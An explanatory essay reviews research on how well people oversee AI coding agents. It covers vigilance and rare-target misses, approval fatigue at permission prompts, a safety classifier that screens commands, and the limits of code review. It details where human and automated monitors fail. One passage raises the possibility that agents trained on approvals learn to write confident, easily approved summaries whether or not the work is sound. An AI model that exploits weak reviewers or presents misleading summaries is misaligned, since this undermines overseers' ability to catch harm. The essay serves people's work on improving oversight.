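People also miss rare things when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

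*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners examine images that stay on the screen until they choose to move on. A permission prompt or a pull request also stays until the reviewer moves on, unlike the skips of Mackworth's pointer, which vanished.

Misses fall by less than faults do, as in the earlier example of agents that improve. At Wolfe's miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher prevalence and 3 of 10 at the lower one.

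The usual explanation is that people give up searching sooner, because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find, and demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, describe a model in which both happen without any loss of sensitivity. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* discusses evidence that people sometimes get used to pressing the "nothing here" key and press it too soon. Mind-wandering may matter more than either. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, concluded that it was the main cause of misses after studying 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

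Expertise doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and US Transportation Security Administration officers. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020) tested professional airport screeners and found that changing the share of bags that contained a target shifted their criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target.

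Agent reviewers may face a harder version of the problem, because they often don't know exactly what fault they are looking for. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for certain specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. A reviewer told to look for "anything wrong", rather than for something specific like commands that delete a database, is searching for a very broad category of things that seldom appear.

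The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. False alarms rose as well, which suggests that the bursts at least partly shifted the criterion, making searchers more willing to report a target. Paired searching did not help, so companies that respond to an incident by adding a second approver may not catch more errors, though two people who review separately might do better than two who search together.

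Being watched helps a little. In *Increasing Visual Search Accuracy by Being Watched*, observation reduced misses and made people readier to report a target, with a partial eta squared of 0.19. This measure is the share of the variation in results that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Videotaping had a much smaller effect in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, at 0.04 on the same measure, compared with 0.62 for the rarity of targets. Logging every approval is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make reviewers much more careful.

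Motivating people with rewards also reduced the effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Inserting artificial targets, the laboratory version of planted errors, has had mixed results. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it improved sensitivity no more than screening every image twice did.

### Reviewers who work at their own pace

Mackworth's observers watched a meaningless pointer that moved at a pace they couldn't control. A colleague reviewing an agent's pull request reads meaningful code and can slow down, reread a line or take a break. Peter Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, has argued that the decrement results largely from forcing people to keep watch in laboratories. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues searched for evidence from real work and found only four studies, although the medical database Medline listed 608 on the decrement. They then ran a much larger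 study of their own.

One study covered 360 experts who examined mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England for signs of breast cancer. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, so cancers were about as rare as harmful actions in the earlier example. The experts chose their own pace and breaks, and spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms.

Their detection of cancer did not measurably decline over 200 women examined without a break of 20 minutes or more. The study was large enough to make this fairly convincing, but it can't exclude a modest decline. Compounded over the 200 women, the margin of error ranges from about 20% lower odds of detection to about 3% higher.

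The experts did, however, recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on. The rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute these changes to a stricter criterion for recall. They also discuss a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. Readers who adopt a stricter criterion can therefore miss almost no additional cancers or a noticeable number, depending on how many doubtful cases they were recalling to begin with.

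Airport screeners have also maintained their performance over long sessions. European Union rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which screeners must take a 10-minute break or rotate to another task. Buser and colleagues call the limit a precaution without clear evidence. In their 2020 experiment, professional screeners inspected simulated bags for an hour, and performance did not fall, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a later four-month field study at an airport. Screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping when they chose, detected as many artificial threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2023) concludes that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration wanes.

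These results make a steep decline within a single session of code review less likely, provided the reviewers control their time. They are weaker evidence that code reviewers can safely speed up. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether a medical image contains something abnormal, so they can safely search faster. A code reviewer can't tell at a glance whether a database migration points to the test database or the production one. Radiologists also look for one disease in one kind of image, while permission prompts can interrupt people's other work every few minutes to ask for a decision. Experiments with permission prompts would be needed to find out whether they cause a decline of their own.

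The classic decrement should carry over better to someone who watches an agent run and interrupts when it goes wrong, because that person doesn't control the pace and a bad action may be visible only briefly. Automated driving also involves watching a machine that usually works, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which drivers detected fewer critical events over time.

The prevalence effect should carry over to both kinds of review, because it occurs in professionals, in people searching at their own pace, and within ordinary working sessions. Its size for text and code is uncertain, because most experiments used pictures and few used targets as rare as one in 1,000.

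Breaks are worthwhile for people who watch agents continuously. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement. When reviewers work at their own pace, a break may mainly change how readily they flag a problem. The mammogram experts were more willing to recall women after a break, and even more so after a night away, but they didn't find more cancers. A rested code reviewer may likewise reject more changes without stopping more harmful ones. There is less evidence for rotation, since the EU rule simply treats a change of task as equivalent to a break.

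Feedback looks more useful than either, but agent reviewers get it unevenly. If they reject a harmless command, the agent stalls and they find out within a minute, but if they approve a harmful change, they may find out weeks later or never. They therefore learn that rejecting things causes trouble and approving things doesn't, which moves their criterion in the wrong direction, toward approving. An organisation can correct some of this by promptly telling reviewers about every fault found later, and who approved it, as long as it doesn't use the information to punish them.

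## How carefully people approve agent actions

People can approve a permission prompt without reading it properly, even though it waits for their answer. The vigilance decrement, which is the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, may explain some of this, but trust and habit also make people less careful, even at the start of a day.

Automation complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result, according to a common definition given in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. It affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Complacency could therefore get worse as agents improve.

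Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that follows repeated requests for approval. It comes from habit, so it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the agent. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Rest helps with the vigilance decrement, and fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue. Complacency can persist after rest, but a visible failure may interrupt it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One examined the AI's work closely at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

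Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Someone asked to approve a disastrous command also sees no visible failure, because the command hasn't run yet.

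### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment tested permission prompts directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

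The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that checks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
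| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. An organisation that adds a human approver behind an AI check shouldn't assume the person will catch what the AI misses.

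The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but the vigilance decrement and complacency could produce the same result, because someone who has answered 50 prompts has also been working for longer and has usually seen the agent behave well 50 times.

The low catch rate at the start may matter more than the later decline. Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so even if breaks fully reversed the decline, they would only bring the catch rate back to about 17%.

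In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the organisers randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If they didn't, the decline could be partly due to which testers reached 50 prompts. People who approve everything without reading probably work faster and see more prompts, so they would make up a larger share of the testers who met the dangerous prompt late. The catch rate would then be lower late in a session even if nobody became less careful. A better test would include only sessions that run past 50 prompts and randomise whether the dangerous command comes early or late.

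The headline figure has weaknesses besides Anthropic's commercial interest in the classifier. The company doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used or how often testers rejected harmless ones. The rejection rate for harmless commands would help show whether testers failed to recognise the danger or were just reluctant to say no.

It's also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption on Anthropic's original chart, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still approve it.

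The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that how much people over-rely on automated systems appears to vary with accountability, among other things. An engineer protecting a real customer database would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

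The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who click through prompts with little at stake, but weaker evidence about careful engineers. Even if those engineers did four times as well, they would stop only 54% of dangerous commands. Anthropic made a similar distinction in March, when it described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

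### When bad requests are common

People have caught a far larger share of bad requests in experiments where such requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action caught an average of 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

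Much of what they let through was fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. If that action were left out, the group's catch rate would have been 68%. But 12 people also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

The contrast with 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study should have been refused, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's. This doesn't prove that rarity caused the difference, because Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "read recent bank transactions", while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command.

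Yan's results also suggest that seeing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. The group that saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the overreach. A second group saw only 10, because an AI model handled the other actions, and approved 46%. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the overreach that reached them.

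The third group's figure isn't directly comparable, because those participants saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause fatigue. Still, a company that halves its prompts should measure whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

### What the prompt leaves out

Reviewers can wrongly approve an action even when they are paying attention. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. Even an alert reviewer may approve the request because the recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary.

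Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this kind of request on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
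| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and slightly more willing to refuse. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last version. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

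These catch rates would probably be lower at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. The better prompts also took at least twice as long to judge as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 prompts a day would take more than nine hours.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. For example, an agent might ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. These figures can't show whether manual or automatic approval is more dangerous, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

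### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving reflexively. That may be true, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it.

If 1% of prompts deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. More generally, if q is the share that deserves refusal, c is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer rejects, then

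approval rate = 1 − [q × c + (1 − q) × f]

If 1% of actions are harmful (q = 1%), a reviewer who stops every harmful action and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones approves about 97% of all actions. A reviewer who ignores the prompts and rejects 3% of them at random also approves 97%, but misses about 97% of the harmful actions.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest a more useful warning sign: people spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. They also warn that tracking this amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure.

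Users reject 3% of single actions and 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more to object to. If each plan covered 16 actions, and each action independently had a 3% chance of prompting an objection, users would reject about 39% of plans without examining any action more closely. Rejecting a plan can also be a convenient way to ask for a revision.

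Users' settings are stronger evidence that people want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says this share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files too. Sixty-two percent of users had turned prompts off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

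Developers say they try to pay more attention to risky requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions, and 77% of them said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so these answers are better evidence of developers' intentions than of their ability to catch dangerous requests.

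Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The serious cases were comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

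This comparison usefully covers people's own work, but much of the gap could come from how the sessions were selected. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm and the safety systems flagged all of them. Suppose also that the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, because they flagged many in which the classifier had blocked something. The share of flagged sessions with serious harm would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

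Users also chose their own mode. If some kept manual approval for high-stakes changes to production, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Assigning the mode at random and counting harm across all sessions would deal with both problems.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If prompts wear people down, asking about everything could let more harm through than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. Software scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

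r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions the person has already reviewed and C is the number they can review before tiring. Turan set s, the loss per extra review, at 0.02, and r_min, the lowest possible reliability, at 0.2. If C is 25, the person stops every dangerous action up to that point. Reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and reaches the minimum of 20% after 65.

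Turan ran 125 actions through this model and had labelled 83 of them dangerous or in need of approval. A dangerous action could get through if the software let it run without review or if the tired reviewer approved it. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

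A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a reviewer who has done more than 25 reviews now stops 60% of dangerous actions, and one more dangerous action is still to come. Reviewing an extra action that has a probability p of being dangerous stops 0.6 × p more dangerous actions on average, but lowers the chance of stopping the later one by 0.02. The extra review therefore helps only if p is above about 3.3%, and p is probably much lower for most routine commands.

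However, Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to data from people. The result depends on that assumption, because if reliability stayed constant, sending every action to the reviewer would always stop the most harm. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue, and two-thirds of the actions are risky, a far higher share than on an ordinary day.

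Anthropic's experiment allows a very rough check. Its testers' rate fell from about 17% to 5% over some 50 prompts, about 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If the prompts caused that fall, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.4% with one dangerous action still to come. Prompts for commands less likely than that to be dangerous would let through more harm than they stopped. But it isn't known whether the prompts caused the fall, so this is a reason to run a randomised study, not yet to choose a particular number of prompts.

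### Losing the skill to judge

Fatigue from one session may be gone by the next morning, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also gradually erodes the overseer's skill. Judging an agent's work takes skill in the work itself, which people keep by practising. When the agent does the work, they practise less and become less able to recognise its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators of a highly automated plant must take over in the hardest situations, even though automation leaves them little practice.

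The most concrete evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months could explain some of the fall.

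Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this is weak evidence of whether those people could review an essay. They also cite interviews in which developers who supervised agents said they felt distant from the code they had to review. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty.

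Most of this evidence concerns people who let AI do or assist with their work, so reviewing isn't necessarily what erodes their skill. An engineer who spends half the week writing code and half reviewing agents might lose very little skill, while someone who only approves prompts could lose a lot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for this reason. A company could test the claim by measuring the same reviewers' catch rates on planted errors every few months.

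One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act while its plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply is reasonable, but it is based on a difference between the tools, and only long-term studies of reviewers could show whether people adapt.

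They add that tired reviewers could make agents harder to supervise. Training agents on users' approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work is sound. They present this plausible mechanism as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

Human reviewers do sometimes stop serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 case in which a person refused a harmful code change proposed by an AI agent. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar contributor's work has had no chance to develop trust in it or a habit of approving it, while a developer answering the fiftieth prompt from a familiar agent has usually developed both.

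## What code review finds and what it misses

Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, someone reviewing a pull request sees the whole change, sets their own pace and can run the code. The evidence on code review is also better, because researchers have studied it for fifty years. Much of that evidence doesn't measure how often reviewers catch defects, though, because teams also review code for other reasons and researchers have often studied those instead.

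Reviewers look for faults, but they also ask for clearer names and simpler structure so the code is easier to change. They learn how the code works, so more than one person can repair it. *First Come First Served* cites studies at Microsoft and Google in which review spread knowledge and strengthened shared ownership of the code. An approval also records that someone other than the author agreed to the change.

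Success at one of these purposes is no evidence of success at another. In the earlier example of the tax bug, a colleague could improve the names in the agent's new function, learn how the company calculates tax and complete the record by approving the change, without noticing that it breaks refunds and costs customers money.

Review records may not show whether a person read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. People may have read some of these without leaving a comment, and they may approve other pull requests without reading them.

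### What reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), classified 388 defects found in nine industrial reviews and 371 found in 23 student reviews. About 75% didn't affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify. Bacchelli and Bird found a similar pattern at Microsoft in 2013. Finding defects was the reason developers and managers most often gave for reviewing code, but only about 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects.

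Both studies report the problems that reviewers found, but not the ones they missed. Suppose a reviewer reports two functional faults and six maintainability problems, so that 75% of the findings concern maintainability. The reviewer caught every functional fault if the change contained only those two, but just 20% of them if it contained ten. Tests may also have removed many functional faults before the review began.

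In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues compared components of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, by review coverage (the share of changes that someone reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part). They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a component after release, and low participation with up to five. This is a concern for organisations that require an approval on everything, because an approval without discussion raises coverage but not participation.

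These are correlations, however, and a team in a hurry may both skip reviews and write worse code. In the Chromium browser project, researchers found that files with more reviewers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size. Risky files may attract more reviewers, and the extra reviewers probably didn't cause the vulnerabilities. Files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had experience reviewing security fixes.

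### Formal inspections and the Cisco study

Code review began as a much more laborious process than it is today. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspections at IBM. About four people each studied the material alone, then met while one of them explained the logic piece by piece. A moderator recorded the errors, and the team left the solutions for later. Fagan recommended limiting sessions to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that.

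He reports that inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna found 38 errors per thousand statements. Tests of the program's individual parts found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors.

This was a single program, and Fagan warned that his IBM results did not represent every situation. The 82% is also the combined catch rate of a team of three to five people. Four people who each caught 35% of errors independently would together catch about 82% (1 − 0.65⁴). Reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors, so each would have to do somewhat better than 35%. The process also took a lot of work, with one four-person inspection of systems software taking 90 to 100 person-hours.

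Most teams now use a lighter method in which reviewers read changes on their own screens without meeting. Some widely quoted numbers about it come from a study at Cisco that the software company SmartBear completed in 2006. According to SmartBear's own summary on CM Crossroads, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews over ten months. SmartBear concluded that people should review about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, read no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Conley quotes the study's finding that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

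SmartBear had a commercial interest in the result. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the study used the company's own review tool, and one of the study's conclusions was that this lightweight style of review is effective. The evidence for the time limit is also weaker than it appears. In its summary, SmartBear derives the limit from its other two recommendations, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour, and then says other studies support it.

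A bigger problem is that SmartBear measured how effective a review was by its "defect density", the number of defects found per line of code. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so density can't give the catch rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers found. Suppose reviewers find 5 of 10 defects in a 100-line change and 10 of 12 in a 400-line change. Density falls from 50 defects per thousand lines to 25, while the catch rate rises from 50% to 83%. Large changes may also have fewer defects per line because they contain more routine code, and people may read some code quickly because it is simple.

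SmartBear also had to judge whether a low defect density meant good code or poor reviewing. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who then found almost no defects. The authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have followed the notes without thinking. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had fixed their mistakes. It therefore attributed low density to poor reviewing when changes were large, but to good preparation when authors had left notes. SmartBear has also told developers that they should find 70% to 90% of defects if they follow its limits, but defect density can't support that figure.

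### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers measure what share of faults reviewers catch by planting known faults in code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers small programs of 75 to 528 lines, each with one to seven planted issues. Developers who reviewed a program without help found a median of 50% of the issues and took 42 minutes on average. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, but some were bugs, such as converting a number to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers who started from an AI-written review also found a median of 50%, and they mostly looked at the code the AI had flagged.

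Security flaws seem to be harder to find. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the differences between them may have come from how readily they flagged something rather than from skill.

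In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two vulnerabilities in one code change and had 150 people review it, most of them software engineers. One flaw exposed sensitive user data in a log. The other protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the logging flaw and seven found the use of MD5. Together they caught 8 of a possible 66, or 12%. Many of those who missed a flaw said they had been concentrating on other things, such as readability, or lacked the knowledge to recognise it. A few assumed that checking security was someone else's job.

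### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Telling reviewers that an AI helped write code may not make them review it more carefully. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels that gave the author's seniority and said whether the author had used AI. The AI label changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, but engineers rated the same code higher when they believed a senior colleague had written it.

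Some participants left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through. The experiment measured opinions of the code and its author, not the share of bugs people found. The labels also described a person who had used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to a pull request that an agent produced alone.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some of it to an AI tool. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it was labelled as AI-written, by up to 60% for a complex passage. People's eyes make shorter jumps between points when they read closely, but the label didn't change the length of these jumps. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled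 code more thoroughly, but their eye movements suggest they only spent longer on it.

The extra time was at most 15 seconds, and the label itself may have caused part of it, since it was brightly highlighted and included the prompt. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't assess whether anyone found them. So neither experiment can show whether people catch more faults when they know AI was involved.

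Evidence from people working with real AI output is also limited. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code trusted a user ID supplied in the request, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. All the participants were programming with an assistant rather than reviewing a colleague's pull request.

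*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, and found that bug fixes did not disproportionately follow AI-labelled pull requests. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could only loosely link fixes to earlier changes.

There are still good reasons to expect agent-written code to be harder to check. One is that reviewers often treat untidy code as a sign that the author was careless or confused, but an agent can write a tidy function that does the wrong thing. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code, yet contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. The study tested models that are now old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

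Reviewers also lack an author who can explain what they meant. One game developer told Khojah and colleagues that when a person writes strangely complex code, there is "probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI immediately looks suspicious. A reviewer can ask the agent why it wrote the code, but a plausible answer doesn't prove that the choice was right. The person who requested the work may not know why the code was written that way either. Reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were concerned about the intent behind AI-written changes and about who would own the code after it was merged.

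Tests can falsely reassure reviewers when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Suppose a company charges tax on the price after a discount, but the agent assumes that tax applies to the full price. It writes a function with this mistake and a test that checks for the same wrong total. The test passes, but would fail if the function were correct. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who believed a machine had written a change looked more at the tests and less at the code. That habit would be particularly unhelpful when the tests repeat the code's mistake.

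A reviewer who compared the code with the original request would be more likely to notice the mistake. Seven of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking experiment used the prompt this way, as a requirement the code had to meet. The comparison can reveal the mistake only if the request mentions the discount rule or the reviewer already knows it.

### Whether better practice would help

Braz and colleagues' experiment partly supports the objection that these poor results come from poor practice. When they told participants to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the use of MD5. The combined catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, a large improvement from an instruction that takes almost no effort to give.

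But someone has to know which kind of fault to mention. An instruction to look for security problems wouldn't help much with the tax calculation, and could draw attention away from it. Braz and colleagues found no further benefit from a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in that change. Some people who missed the use of MD5 didn't know it was unsafe, and the checklist didn't supply enough of that knowledge.

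Checklists have had mixed results in other studies too. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that they help in complex reviews but may reduce performance in simpler ones. In one online experiment, 67 developers reviewed three changes unaided, with a checklist, or with a checklist that guided them through the review. On average, they found 12.5% of the defects in a small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in two larger ones. The checklist seemed to help with the hardest change and the guided version with the small one, but the researchers could not establish a clear overall benefit. The experiment was a weak test of either checklist because so few developers found any defects.

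*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also describes evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well. Splitting a large change into pieces may not solve the problem. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave 14 people one pull request that combined two changes, and another 14 people the same changes as two pull requests. The reviewers who got two pull requests raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects, possibly because they still had the same amount of code to understand. However, an experiment with 28 people could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

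Changing the reading order may help a little. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes an experiment in which people who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the main code. That could be useful when an agent wrote both. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that reviewers also comment more on the files they see first, so a team could put the riskiest file at the top.

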